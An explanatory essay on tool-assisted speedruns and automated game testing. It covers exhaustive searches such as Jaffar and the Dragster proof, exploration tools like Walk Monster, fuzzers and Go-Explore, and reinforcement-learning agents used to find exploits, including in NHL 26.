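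The notes to a run by eien86 (2021), in *eien86's DOS Prince of Persia in 13:08.53*, give the number of re-records for each level. The first level takes 243 frames, about 20 seconds, and needed 16.6 billion. With only two choices per frame, there would be more than 10⁷³ lists of that length. The count for all the levels is 817,608,423,040. (The notes also mention a few trillion states per level, which doesn't fit these figures.)

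Jaffar ran on a supercomputer and used SDLPoP, an open-source version of the game that fans had reconstructed from the original program. eien86 then had to play the inputs back in the original game on an emulator, which also checked that the reconstruction was accurate enough for this purpose.

*eien86's DOS Prince of Persia in 12:59.65* (eien86, 2021), the notes to an earlier version submitted in May, reports a time 28 seconds faster than the human record and 10 seconds faster than the total of the best human times for each segment. eien86 reports that brute force proved the route through the first level optimal. For most other levels, eien86 claims only that the program found the fastest way along a route people had already chosen.

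People found the largest shortcuts by going through the game frame by frame and watching its memory. In level 7, the player makes a guard walk backwards through a set of slicing blades, saves him from a fatal fall by leaving the room and coming back, and then uses him to get through a door. The May notes list new skips in levels 7 and 8. By June eien86 had added one in level 4, which the search had covered in May, but only along the old route. eien86 called level 9 "still ripe for skips" and thought that better use of memory might let the program search 10 to 100 times more widely and find some by itself.

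A successor, JaffarPlus, works with several consoles, though eien86 warned on TASVideos that it had little documentation and was hard to learn. The TASVideos notes for a run of the Master System version of *Prince of Persia* list a machine with 128 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Such machines aren't enough for every game, and eien86's TASVideos profile lists *Metroid* as delayed until someone finds a sensible way to reduce the search.

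A search along a fixed route can miss glitches like the one used in a run of the Super Nintendo version. In *Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383*, Challenger (2026) used only 62,095 re-records and skipped 15 of the game's 20 levels in the first minute. The player opens the pause menu and chooses to end the game on the last frame before moving to another room. The game runs for one more frame, in which it draws the new room using outdated memory addresses. If the prince is in the wrong place, the game overwrites part of its own data, such as the number of the current level. The move lists that eien86 published for the DOS game consist almost entirely of arrow keys and Shift, so a similar search would have found this glitch only if somebody had included the menu.

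In some games, players can do more than damage data. They can make the console run a program of their own, which is called arbitrary code execution. A glitch makes the processor run data as instructions, and the player has arranged that data beforehand, for example by moving objects into particular positions. These first instructions can store whatever the controller sends next, so the player can enter a longer program through the buttons. Cook and colleagues mention a run of *Super Mario World* that writes and executes code in this way. At a charity marathon in 2014, TASBot, a device that sends recorded inputs to a real console, used the glitch to turn the game into *Pong* and *Snake*. One run of *Super Mario Bros. 3* reaches the ending in 13 frames by pressing A about 8,000 times per second, which exploits a flaw in how the console reads its controller. The function f, which describes the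 whole machine, doesn't change in any of these runs, but the game's rules no longer limit what the player can do.

### By hand or by search

Cook and colleagues write that tool-assisted runs "are not guided by AI search" and that people make them manually. As a general statement, this was wrong when the paper appeared in 2025. The program Jaffar had searched every level of *Prince of Persia* four years earlier, and a run of the Nintendo Entertainment System version is described as "bot-aided" in its TASVideos notes. Jaffar doesn't learn from experience, but breadth-first search is a basic AI method, and Cook and colleagues list heuristic search among their paper's keywords.

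The statement fits the *Super Mario 64* run much better. The run's notes credit individual players for each improvement and explain how they thought of it, without mentioning a solver. The statement is also partly true of *Prince of Persia*, because people chose the route, wrote the rules and discovered the skips. Jaffar then found better movement than people could, including ways to influence the random numbers so that guards got out of the way sooner.

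### The fastest possible time in *Dragster*

*Dragster*, a racing game that Activision released for the Atari 2600 console in 1980, is small enough for a complete search. A race lasts less than six seconds. The company advertised a time of 5.74 seconds for players to beat, though one of its employees had achieved 5.64. In 1982 a player named Todd Rogers claimed 5.51, and nobody else did better than 5.61. A speedrunner called Omnigamer analyzed the program to find out how Rogers could have achieved his time.

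The player has only two controls that matter, the gas and the clutch. Releasing the clutch shifts up a gear. The program updates each of the two cars on alternate frames, or about 30 times per second. As Omnigamer explains on TASVideos, the rules for each update are short:

- The speed limit is the reading of the tachometer, which measures engine speed, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 or 8 in gears 1 to 4. A high reading adds a small bonus. The engine blows up if the reading reaches 32.
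- Below the limit, the car gains 2 units of speed. Above it, the car loses 1. With the clutch in, its speed doesn't change.
- The program adds the speed to the distance covered, and the race ends at 24,832 units.
- The tachometer goes up by 1 if the gas is on and down by 1 if it is off. The program checks the gas on every update in first gear, but only on every second, fourth and eighth in the higher gears.
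- If the speed is more than 16 below the limit, the tachometer goes down by 1, so shifting up too soon costs engine speed.

The checks in the higher gears follow a counter that is already running before the race, so the result also depends on when the race starts, which gives eight cases. The game's clock advances once per update, so the only possible times near the record are 5.51, 5.54, 5.57 and 5.61 seconds.

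Omnigamer built a spreadsheet of these rules, and the fastest finish it produced was 5.57 seconds. Omnigamer couldn't find a way to reach 5.51, even with the car starting in first gear or already moving slightly. Omnigamer had tested only the obvious alternatives, but expected a complete search to be possible, since a good race needs just nine or ten gear shifts over about 250 frames.

There are about 2 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose ten frames out of 250, so trying them all would take a long time. In a discussion of the problem on a forum for Atari owners (Jentzsch and andrewg, 2017), Jentzsch suggested dropping any attempt well behind the best so far in both distance and a combination of speed and gear. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a proof would have to show that such an attempt can never catch up.

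Merging equivalent states avoids this difficulty. Distance does not affect the other variables, so if two lists of inputs lead to the same speed, gear, tachometer reading and clutch position at the same moment, the one with less distance can never overtake the other. The search can therefore discard it. There are roughly 80,000 such combinations and 167 updates in a race of 5.57 seconds, so a table of about 14 million entries is enough for each starting case. Building the best results for long stretches from those for shorter ones is called dynamic programming.

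A player called MrWint wondered whether the spreadsheet matched the game and wrote a program to search for the best solutions. The game has only about 800 instructions, so MrWint disassembled it again and reported the results on TASVideos. Omnigamer's rules were right, but one starting condition was wrong. Omnigamer had written that a reset clears all the relevant memory, but the tachometer keeps its reading from the previous game, so a race can begin with readings that the spreadsheet excluded. MrWint calculated the best result for every possible reading and all eight starting cases. The best time was still 5.57, and in two of the eight cases it was only 5.61.

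*Dragster*, a separate analysis, reached the same answer using dynamic programming. It found that a car can cover at most 24,930 units in 5.57 seconds. A car that finished in 5.54 seconds would reach 25,085 units by then at the top speed of 253, and 24,931 even at 99, the slowest it could be going after covering the track in that time. Both distances exceed the maximum, so a 5.54 finish is impossible. MrWint lists how far past the finish line the car gets in each of the six cases that allow 5.57, and adding 24,832 to these figures gives the distances in *Dragster*. This match is good evidence that both searches were complete, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the rules if both used the same ones.

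The second aim of Omnigamer's run was to stop pressing buttons as early as possible and let the car roll over the line. MrWint also improved this part by a frame. Omnigamer had assumed that the upper car reached the best point in the counter's cycle first, but the lower car did. With the best start, the player can let go after 2.77 seconds, and the car finishes at 8.55 seconds.

Twin Galaxies, which kept the record, also had the hardware tested. According to TechRaptor, it asked the electronics expert Ben Heck to work with Rogers, and they couldn't reproduce the 5.51. Rogers disputed the analysis and said Activision had verified the time in 1982 from a photograph. Twin Galaxies removed the record in 2018 and banned him. TASVideos (2018) lists 5.57 as the fastest possible time. Omnigamer said nobody could tell whether the claim came from cheating, faulty hardware or something else.

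*How fast can't games be completed?* proposes going further and writing a formal proof of the minimum time that a computer can check. This would first require defining the Atari 2600 mathematically, including how each instruction changes the machine's state. According to the proposal, the proof would assume that this definition is correct, and otherwise "won't quite prove what we think it does". Omnigamer's spreadsheet had a similar fault, so a proof based on it would have covered only races that start with certain tachometer readings. The conclusion happened to hold for the other races too, but MrWint had to go back to the program to find that out.

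### Two frames in *Super Mario Bros.*

On October 31, 2026, the speedrunner Niftski finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes and 54.299 seconds, the fastest time by a human. The fastest tool-assisted run under the same rules, which a player called Maru made in 2019, takes 4:54.265, or about two frames (0.034 seconds) less. Both times start when the player gains control of Mario and end when Mario touches the axe in the last level.

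Another tool-assisted run, by HappyLee, takes 4:54.032, 14 frames less than Maru's. It uses tricks that require pressing left and right at the same time, which a standard controller prevents and the rules for human runs forbid, so Niftski's time isn't comparable with HappyLee's. The two tool-assisted runs are solutions to different search problems, since HappyLee's has a larger set of possible inputs in each frame. The same two runs appear elsewhere as 4:57.31 and 4:57.54 because TASVideos measures time differently.

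The human record is so close partly because the game moves on to the next level only at intervals of 21 frames, or about 0.35 seconds. A player who loses a few frames often gets them back while waiting. Since 2023, the best human runs have matched Maru's in every level but the last, which has no such wait and accounts for the remaining two-frame difference.

Cook and colleagues point out that a human can match the best tool-assisted run but never beat it for long, because someone could record the human's inputs as the new tool-assisted record. This doesn't show that 4:54.265 is the minimum. *Speedrunning and path integrals* (2024) notes that there is no theoretical method for constructing an optimal run of *Super Mario Bros.*, nor any proof that only one exists. An improvement in any of the seven earlier levels would shorten the run only if it reached the previous 21-frame interval, while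 saving a single frame in the last level would be enough to shorten it.

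## Programs that map where a player can go

Several programmers and researchers have written programs that try to reach as many different places or states in a game as possible. Software testers call the share reached "coverage". A program that looks for errors needs to explore widely because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. It can't work like a solver such as Jaffar, which looks for the fastest way to one goal and discards everything else.

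### Walk Monster

*The Witness* is a puzzle game by Jonathan Blow in which the player walks around an island. In 2012, while the game was in development, the programmer Casey Muratori wrote a tool called Walk Monster to test its movement code. The name comes from an early version of *Quake*, which printed messages beginning "walkmonster in wall at" when a monster appeared partly inside the scenery. Muratori wanted to know everywhere a player could go. He thinks many studios release their games without knowing this.

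Muratori decided against checking the collision geometry for small gaps and other flaws because this would test the level data and not the movement code. The code can produce errors even when the data are correct, as the wall correction in *Super Mario Bros.* does.

Muratori therefore built the tool around a function called DriveTowardPoint, which uses the game's own collision code to try walking in a straight line between two points. It returns whether the walk succeeded and what got in the way. The function doesn't run the rest of the game loop, so it can test large areas quickly, but it misses errors that depend on what the collision system has stored from earlier movement. He also wrote a slower test that sends the game artificial mouse and keyboard events.

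He then had to decide which walks to try, and went through three methods:

1. Rapidly exploring random tree: pick a random target anywhere in the world, find the nearest point already reached, walk from there towards the target, and record where the walk ends. Some rooms stayed almost empty even after many attempts, because few random targets fell inside them.
2. Flood fill: from each new point, try a step in each of eight directions, skipping any target too close to an existing one. This filled open ground evenly, but walks that hit an obstacle ended off the regular grid. The steps from those points spread back over ground the tool had already covered.
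3. Directional sampling: look for a recorded point nearby in each of eight directions. If there is none, walk a fixed distance that way and record where the walk ends. If there is one, walk to it, and record a new point if something blocks the way.

The third method worked well because it adds few unnecessary points on open ground and more along the edges, where holes are likely. Muratori also added a check there. When two connected points both come from collisions, the tool starts halfway between them and walks outwards. If it hits nothing within a very short distance, it keeps searching in that area.

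After a few days of work, Walk Monster had found that the movement code handled slopes badly, which let players walk on slopes on the side of a platform where they shouldn't have been able to. It had also found an invisible rock, left behind when somebody deleted the visible one but not its collision shape. Elsewhere, it could walk through rocks that should have been solid, but only from left to right. Muratori confirmed that players could too, though he didn't yet know why. An analysis of the geometry might have found the leftover rock, but not the faulty handling of slopes.

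The resulting map is a sample, so the tool can miss a narrow gap. Muratori notes that only an infinite number of points could show the exact shape of the walkable area. DriveTowardPoint also has no setting for the player's starting speed. This suits *The Witness*, where players can't jump and momentum hardly matters. In *Super Mario 64*, whether a wall stops Mario depends on his speed, so a similar tool would have to record his speed as well as his position.

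### Keeping an archive of states

For games with more complicated movement, a program can save and reload whole game states. It keeps an archive, which at first holds only the starting state, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a state from the archive.
2. Load it into the game.
3. Try some inputs, often random ones.
4. Store the resulting states that count as new.

A program can find a short trick without an archive. Cook and colleagues showed this with the spike jump in the original version of *Celeste*, where spikes kill the character only if the character is moving towards them. A player can jump up through the spikes from below, touch the floor to regain the mid-air dash, and then jump off again. The researchers generated random lists of inputs, ran each one from the start of a test level and scored the outcome. The program rediscovered the spike jump after a short series of runs.

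Cook and colleagues distinguish this from glitch hunting because the test level came from a game that teaches speedrunning techniques, so they knew the trick was possible there. To find a different way across the spikes, the program would have to reject the spike jump, which is hard because the trick works with many timings and with irrelevant button presses mixed in. They suggest accepting only faster solutions, or using levels that nobody knows how to beat.

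They also simplified the search by adding inputs only on every fifth frame, which excludes tricks that need a press on an exact frame in between. Other projects have similar restrictions. In a competition for programs that play a game like *Super Mario Bros.*, the programs could choose inputs 25 times per second, while the original game runs at about 60 frames per second. Speedrunners of *Resident Evil 7* change the frame rate in the settings menu several times during a run, but Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing program that could use a game's settings.

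Random inputs from a fixed start rarely complete a trick that has many steps. Suppose a place takes ten consecutive steps to reach, and random inputs achieve each step once in a hundred attempts. A program that always starts from the beginning will succeed once in 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, attempts. A program that saves the state after each step and continues from there needs about 10 × 100 = 1,000 attempts, but only if it can identify each of the ten steps as new.

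Jaffar stores states too, but it merges only those it treats as identical. A program that explores a large game has to merge similar states as well, or it will run out of memory. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, calls each group of similar states a bucket. According to Antithesis' *What's the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?*, so many states fall into one bucket that the company's program scores them and uses only a few. For *Castlevania*, an action game, the score favoured full health and time left on the clock. The program may therefore discard a state that scores lower but would have led to a glitch.

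### Fuzzers that play *Super Mario Bros.*

Many fuzzers, such as the widely used AFL, keep an archive of inputs. AFL tracks which block of code runs after which, and adds an input to the archive if it causes a transition that no earlier input caused. This measure doesn't work well for games, because mostly the same code moves Mario at the beginning of a level and at the end.

In *Ijon* (2020), Aschermann and colleagues let a person mark variables for the fuzzer to track. According to their code page, *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, this usually takes one line. In a maze, for example, a person can mark the player's two coordinates, and the fuzzer then treats any input that reaches a new square as new. Another annotation keeps the largest value of one variable for each value of another, such as the furthest right Mario has got at each height.

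*SandPuppy*, a paper by Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, describes a program that chooses the variables automatically. The program runs a fuzzer for an hour and records the value of every integer variable. A variable that keeps rising or falling is probably a counter, and two variables that change equally often on nearby lines of code may belong together, as coordinates do. The program identified the variables for Mario's position without help.

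Paliath and colleagues ran AFL and SandPuppy on each of the game's 32 levels for up to 200 hours and compared the results with IJON's. Each program had three runs per level:

| Program | Levels finished in all three runs | Levels finished in one or two runs | Levels never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| IJON | 26 | 2 | 4 |
| SandPuppy | 28 | 2 | 2 |

On the first level, AFL typically got 69% of the way, while SandPuppy finished in about 28 hours. IJON and SandPuppy both failed on levels 2-1 and 4-4. In 2-1 they stopped at 94% of the distance because Mario has to use a spring, which doesn't work in the version of the game that IJON's developers modified. In 4-4 they got just over 80% of the way, and Mario kept running into a dead end. This is presumably a weakness of measuring progress by position, since a dead end can still take Mario further right.

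SandPuppy also finished levels 6-2 and 8-4, which IJON did not. Paliath and colleagues think it succeeded because it runs several fuzzers at once, each tracking different variables, and shares inputs among them. This lets a fuzzer with a poor measure of progress improve on another's partial solution. AFL++, a later version of AFL, has since adopted IJON's annotations, and Docs.rs' *afl 0.18.1* demonstrates them on a maze of 31 by 31 squares.

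Antithesis reports that its program finishes the whole of *Super Mario Bros.* in about 45 minutes on a 2018 workstation processor. The program receives only the memory locations of Mario's two coordinates and of the level number. SandPuppy took much longer, but the two used different set-ups. Antithesis's program also reached the Minus World, the glitched level that players enter by clipping through a wall. It clipped through walls so rarely that a map of where it spent its time shows the normal outlines of the levels. With the same settings, the program found a bug while playing a much harder set of fan-made levels, but got stuck near the end. TestFlows' *Testing Super Mario Using a Behavior Model Autonomously (Part 1)* describes another implementation of this approach.

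### Covering a three-dimensional map

Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore, an archive method, in 2019 and used it to play Atari games. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022) adapted it in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* to find every location a player can reach. They tested it on three maps in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used commercial game engine.

Sixteen simulated players move around a map at once and share an archive of positions. A position counts as new if it is more than one metre from every stored position. Every 128 steps, the program moves each player back to a stored position and lets it act at random. Lu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to restart. One picks a position with probability proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of earlier visits, so it favours rarely visited places. The other sets goals at points on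 the navigation mesh, a map of walkable areas that the game's own characters use to find their way. It favours stored positions close to goals that the program has not yet reached.

The researchers planted two bugs in the smallest map, which was about 100 metres square. One let a player climb the boundary wall and fall off the map, and the other let a player walk inside a solid block. The program consistently found both in runs of about 30 minutes. On a city map 1.5 kilometres square, it ran for 10 hours on a single machine and found several places where players could leave the intended area. Lu and colleagues flagged such places automatically by looking for positions more than three metres from the mesh.

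Lu and colleagues describe the city map as fully covered, by which they mean the goals on the mesh, not every metre of ground. On the small map, the program recorded about 2,600 positions. The city map's mesh has about 200 times the surface, so the same density would give about 520,000 positions, but the program recorded about 200,000. Restarting near unreached goals covered the mesh fastest but found far fewer distinct positions than restarting in rarely visited places. It can also waste time beside a goal that nobody can reach. Lu and colleagues recommend combining the two restart methods.

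Programs without an archive made little progress on the larger maps. One acted at random from the starting point, and another used reinforcement learning with a reward for unfamiliar observations. When the researchers let the learning program restart from stored positions too, it was faster than random movement at first but then fell behind. They suggest it may have tended toward areas where it had earned rewards before.

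Searches that use position to decide whether a state is new are well suited to finding missing walls and misplaced surfaces. But a player who makes backwards long jumps on a lift in *Super Mario 64* gains enormous speed while staying in almost the same place. A program that archives only one state per position could discard the fast Mario as a repeat of the slow one. Storing speed as well would help, but each extra variable multiplies the number of states. If the program distinguished 100 speeds, the 200,000 positions on the city map could become 20 million states.

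Very slow changes are hard to detect for a similar reason. The platform that rises 13 units per hour on the Wii takes about 4.6 minutes to rise by one unit. A program that tried inputs for a few seconds at a time and rounded heights to whole units would record no change, so it would get no signal to keep waiting. Antithesis gives the more extreme example of Windows 95, which crashed after running for 49.7 days, so a tester mainly had to leave the computer on to find the bug.

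### Comparing screenshots

In *Taking the Scenic Route*, Zhan, Aytemiz and Smith (2018) used screenshots instead of choosing game variables. They wanted to collect varied moments for playtesting tools and for search engines that find scenes in games. They used a neural network trained to predict a game's memory from its picture to turn each screenshot into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar moments had similar lists.

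The search uses the random tree that Muratori tried first, but in a 256-dimensional space instead of on the ground. Muratori had concluded that the method is better suited to spaces with many dimensions. In each step, the program picks a random point in the space, loads the stored state closest to it, holds a random combination of buttons for half a second and stores the result, however close it is to states already stored. The search spreads out because states at the edge of the explored region are closest to more of the random points.

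In *Super Mario World*, the program got from switching on the console to playing a level within two minutes of game time. Starting from the beginning of a level, it finished within five minutes, using fewer than 600 steps. It was slow at first because it stored many moments from the animations between scenes, which look different from one another but give the player no control. Pressing random buttons got through the menus almost as fast as a human did, but then stopped finding much variety. A combination of the two, which pressed random buttons for the first half of the time and then grew trees from 100 of the states it had reached, worked better than either alone.

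Zhan and colleagues measured coverage by the total variance of the stored points, or how widely they are spread. By this measure, the tree overtook the human player in *Super Mario World*, but that player was one of the researchers, with "imperfect gameplay skill". Over ten minutes on selected games for four consoles, no method was consistently the best. The measure also increases with variety in what appears on the screen, and the study did not count glitches. The program would treat two states as the same if they produced the same picture, even if they differed in a hidden variable such as the destination of a pipe in *Super Mario Bros.*

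### Catching up with teenagers at *Tetris*

In *Tetris*, the player arranges falling pieces to complete rows, which then disappear. The pieces fall faster at higher levels, and the game continues until the player loses. The game has no map to cover, so a search needs a different measure of progress. *My quest to see all of Tetris* (Grieser, 2026) describes how Antithesis looked for one over several years. It is a company's account of its own product, though it openly describes failures.

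A typical set-up feeds random inputs to 32 copies of the Nintendo Entertainment System game in an emulator. The program groups game states into buckets by the number of pieces played and the column where the last piece landed, and keeps the highest-scoring state it has found for each bucket. At first, the score favoured low stacks and pieces placed far down the board, and penalised "bubbles", empty squares enclosed by other pieces.

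This version stalled around level 15. Two of Grieser's colleagues then linked the buckets in a graph, with a reward for getting from one to the next, and had the program look for the path with the highest total reward. The new version reached level 41 overnight.

Players had long regarded level 29 of Tetris as the end because the pieces fall so fast there. In 2020, the teenager Eric Tolt reached level 38 by tapping the buttons rapidly. Other players learned to drum their fingers on the back of the controller, which is faster and less tiring. In 2023, 13-year-old Willis Gibson used this technique to reach level 157, where he became the first person to crash the game. Hamilton (2024) reported this as the first time anyone had beaten the game, in *After almost 40 years, someone finally beat ‘Tetris’*.

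In October 2024, 16-year-old Michael Artiaga got past level 255 in Tetris, after which the level counter returns to 0. Players call this a "rebirth". According to Popular Science's *Is Tetris infinite?*, he cleared 3,300 lines in 81 minutes to get there. Artiaga used a cartridge modified to avoid the game's crashes, but a glitch still forced him to clear 810 lines on level 235 instead of the usual ten.

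Grieser resumed work in April 2025 with a new objective function:

score = −(L + 50)·B² + 10·D + 30·C + 50·R + P.

Here L is the level, B the number of bubbles, D the total depth at which pieces have landed, C the number of lines cleared and P the score shown on the screen. R measures how ready the board is for clearing four lines at once, which earns the most points. R rises from 0 to 30 as the player builds a deeper gap for the long straight piece. The program also ran a version without R, because clearing one line at a time works better in some glitchy parts of the game.

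The program soon passed level 150 but stopped at 160. Even runs that started from level 159 and continued for hours got no further. Grieser assumed that the game's code had become too fragile at that point and that the program would need special rules to get through. He then had to put the project aside for other work.

When Grieser returned in January 2026, he found that the mistake was in his own code. The game stores the number of cleared lines in two bytes. The lower byte uses binary-coded decimal, in which each half of the byte holds one decimal digit, while the upper byte is an ordinary number that counts hundreds. Grieser's 2020 code read both bytes as binary-coded decimal. The two readings agree up to 1,599 lines, when the upper byte is 15. At 1,600 lines the upper byte becomes 16, which is 10 in hexadecimal, and his code read this as ten hundreds. The count therefore dropped from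 1,599 to 1,000, which reduced the score by 30 × 599 = 17,970 points. Because of this drop, the program treated clearing the next line as a large step backwards and never continued from there.

The game's developers had not expected anyone to clear more than 300 lines, and Grieser's code was correct for more than five times that number. Nobody could have told his error from a barrier in the game by looking at the results alone. A search may therefore stop finding anything new because it has reached the limit of what it can measure, even if the game has more to find.

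With the error corrected, the program soon reached level 255 and a rebirth. It also found several glitches that Grieser could not find described anywhere. In one, the game freezes at level 255 and the score changes to FBFBFB. Another changes the colours of the whole screen a few levels before the rebirth.

The program also seems to have influenced which pieces appeared, though nobody had programmed it to. In a run that achieved a rebirth, the straight piece appeared more often than the others, and the awkward S and Z pieces less often. The player's inputs affect the game's random number generator, and the program kept the states that survived longest, which probably favoured inputs that produced good pieces.

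Grieser used the FCEUX emulator to find and replay these runs, and a real console might behave differently. Biggieblog's *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* describes a separate recording that plays to level 256 in FCEUX without modification to prevent crashes. Vi Grey, who had reproduced an earlier recording on original hardware, tried this one's inputs on a console, and the game crashed at level 160.

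## Reinforcement learning agents that find exploits

The archive programs in the previous section mostly try random inputs from stored states. A reinforcement learning agent also begins with random inputs, but it adjusts a neural network to make actions that led to reward more likely. After enough training, it can perform long sequences of jumps and turns that random inputs would almost never produce.

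A reinforcement learning agent finds holes in a level because its reward contains no information about how the designers want people to play. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. If the intended route takes 200 steps, the reward is worth 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 at the start. If a wall along the way has no collision shape and the direct route through it takes only 50 steps, the reward is worth 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. A person who sees the wall may never try walking into it, but once the agent has passed through it by accident a few times, training makes the agent prefer that route, just as it would if the wall were an open door.

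The agent still has to find the hole by chance, and the hole has to lead to more reward. An agent that earns reward only at the goal gets no reward for returning to a gap that leads off the edge of the map. The exploits an agent finds therefore depend heavily on what the researchers reward.

### Early experiments, 2019 to 2022

Much of the early work came from the game publisher Electronic Arts. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) tested agents in a level with a wall that had no collision mesh. The learning agent walked through the wall, but a scripted agent did not because it planned its path on the level's navigation mesh, which marks walkable areas. The learning agents also found all five places that the researchers had designed to trap characters.

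To find holes that don't lead to a goal, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded agents for visiting unfamiliar places. The program stores a position as new if it is more than 5 metres from every stored position. Otherwise it adds 1 to the visit count N of the nearest stored position. The reward is

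0.5 × (1 − N/500),

which falls to zero after 500 visits.

The researchers built a map 500 metres square, with lifts, climbable walls and places that a player can reach only by a series of jumps. They used 320 agents to train one shared network. Each agent played for a minute at a time and then restarted from a stored position, usually one that the agents had rarely visited. In about 24 hours, the agents reached 90% of the estimated 25,000 positions. Agents that restarted in the same way but acted at random reached only the easily accessible areas.

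Lu and colleagues later found, by contrast, that a learning program with restarts did worse than random movement. One possible reason for the difference is that Gordillo and colleagues designed their map around difficult movement, where learned skill helps more.

Curiosity produces a great many recorded routes without indicating which of them are errors. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, dealt with this by recording a person taking the intended route to each of four goals, six times per goal. Their agents received the reward

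R = α·C + (1 − α)·M + E,

where C measures how unfamiliar the situation is, M measures how closely the agent imitates the recordings, and E is a reward for being at the goal. At the start of each episode, the program picks α at random between 0 and 1 and gives it to the agent as an input. A single network therefore learns the whole range of behaviour from copying the person to avoiding the person's route altogether. After training, the program takes the routes that reached a goal with α at 0.5 or more, and flags those with an average unfamiliarity above a threshold.

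The researchers had inserted bugs into the map by hand, and compared their method with three simpler rewards:

| Reward | States covered (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT (α varies) | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Fixed mix of curiosity and imitation | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |

Agents driven only by curiosity covered the most ground but found fewer bugs than CCPT. One flagged route used a glitch that allowed endless jumps in mid-air. Sestini and colleagues note that the agent had learned to use this glitch and was not just triggering it at random. They also tried the method on a *Doom* level without enemies, where it flagged a route through a tiny gap between two walls.

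CCPT needs a separate training run for each area, and it can miss bugs far from the recorded routes. An unfamiliar route may also be a legitimate one that the person recording didn't think of.

An earlier study, *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer, 2019), compared agents with human testers. The researchers made three games with four levels each, played on grids of at most 10 by 11 squares. In each game, the player fetches a key and leaves through a door. The researchers put 45 bugs into the rules, for example by deleting lines from the list of what happens when two objects meet. Fifteen people then tested the games and produced 427 recordings.

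Walking into a wall to test it normally changes nothing in the game, so a reward for progress would not encourage it. Rewarding every attempt would teach the agent to keep walking into the same wall. Ariyurek and colleagues therefore gave their agents a memory of which objects they had tested and from which side, and limited how often the same test could earn a reward.

One type of agent took its goals from the designer's chart of how the game should proceed, with one odd action added to each path, such as attacking the key. Another type inferred its goals from recordings of people playing. Together, the 15 people found all the bugs in the second game and 90% in each of the others. The best agents found every bug in the smallest game, but about 10% fewer than the people in the second, and they fell further behind in the third. An agent that followed the chart without the odd actions found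 just over 40% of the bugs in the second game. The agent with odd actions did better than most individual testers.

The researchers could score this automatically because they had written down what each game should do. The bugs were in the rules of simple games, and the study didn't test the game engine, so it provides little evidence about errors in motion and collision.

### Scoring exploits in *NHL 26*

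A trained agent tends to settle on one good solution, which is a drawback for testers who want a list of problems. EA's researchers faced this problem in *NHL 26*, an ice hockey game in which a program controls the goalkeeper. If players find a type of shot that the goalkeeper handles badly from a certain place, they can score with it repeatedly. Human playtesters look for such shots and must repeat the search whenever the developers change the game or the goalkeeper. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents to search for these exploits in a development version of the game.

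These exploits are flaws in where the goalkeeper stands and how it reacts, not physics bugs. They are therefore more like a real team's weakness against a certain kind of attack than like Mario passing through a wall.

In the test, one attacker starts near the centre line and faces only the goalkeeper. The agent has the same buttons and sticks as a human player. It acts only once every five frames, and the program smooths its stick movements, so that people can reproduce what it finds. It earns a reward for each goal, plus smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game rates as promising.

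The researchers first trained 20 agents independently from different random starting points. Training took between 16 and 152 minutes per agent. Nine learned a snap shot from the left side and eleven learned a backhand from the right. More runs would probably have produced the same two shots, so developers would have had to fix both before the agents were likely to find other exploits.

Fuchs and colleagues then changed the reward after each find:

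1. Train an agent until it scores in 90% of its attempts, or until it has gone 50,000 training steps without improving.
2. Let it play until it has scored 100 goals. Record the average position from which it shot and its most common type of shot.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the agent scores in less than 10% of its attempts.
4. Train a new agent from scratch. Its reward is zero if it scores with a type of shot on the list from within 2 metres of the position recorded for it.
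5. Repeat with the longer list.

The new agent can still shoot from a listed position with a different type of shot, or take the same type of shot from further away. The reward doesn't change while an agent is training, which the researchers expected to make learning more stable than in earlier methods that learned a measure of variety at the same time. Testers without expertise in machine learning can also understand a distance of 2 metres and change it to 4 if the results are too similar. They can start the list with their own strategies, such as a way of scoring that the designers approve of or an exploit the designers haven't managed to fix.

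On one PC, a run of 10 agents took 14 hours and a run of 30 took 48. In each run, the first ten agents found both of the earlier strategies and eight others. New strategies then became rarer in the longer run, where only nine of the last 20 agents scored often enough to be listed, and the researchers stopped there.

Fuchs and colleagues showed the results of their first run to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The researchers had used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The match is a good check because nobody had planted the flaws for the agents to find. But the researchers don't report how many exploits the testers had found in total, so we can't calculate a success rate. They also don't say whether any of the other strategies were exploits that the testers had missed.

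The researchers had built the tool to find unexpected ways of scoring, but it recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot. The agents surprised them by scoring some goals without shooting, so these goals were missing from the list. The researchers corrected this by using the puck's last position before the goal when there was no shot.

Averaging the shot positions can cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent shoots equally often from two places 5 metres apart. The average position is 2.5 metres from each, so the excluded circle contains neither place and the next agent can earn full reward for the same behaviour. In a milder, real case, one agent used two positions depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the circle.

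The method also can't confirm that developers have fixed an exploit. The two runs found mostly similar strategies, but each found at least one that the other did not, so if an exploit is missing from a new run, the agents may have overlooked it. Replaying the old agent can't confirm a fix either, because training fits an agent so closely to the goalkeeper's behaviour that a slight change can make it fail even if the weakness remains. Testers therefore have to imitate the old strategy by hand. They also have to judge which strategies are exploits, since a high-scoring shot may be skilful play.

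### Planted bugs and wild bugs

Researchers often plant bugs in a game to see whether a program finds them. Because they know how many they planted, they can calculate the share the program found. With accidental bugs, they can count the ones it found but don't know how many remain.

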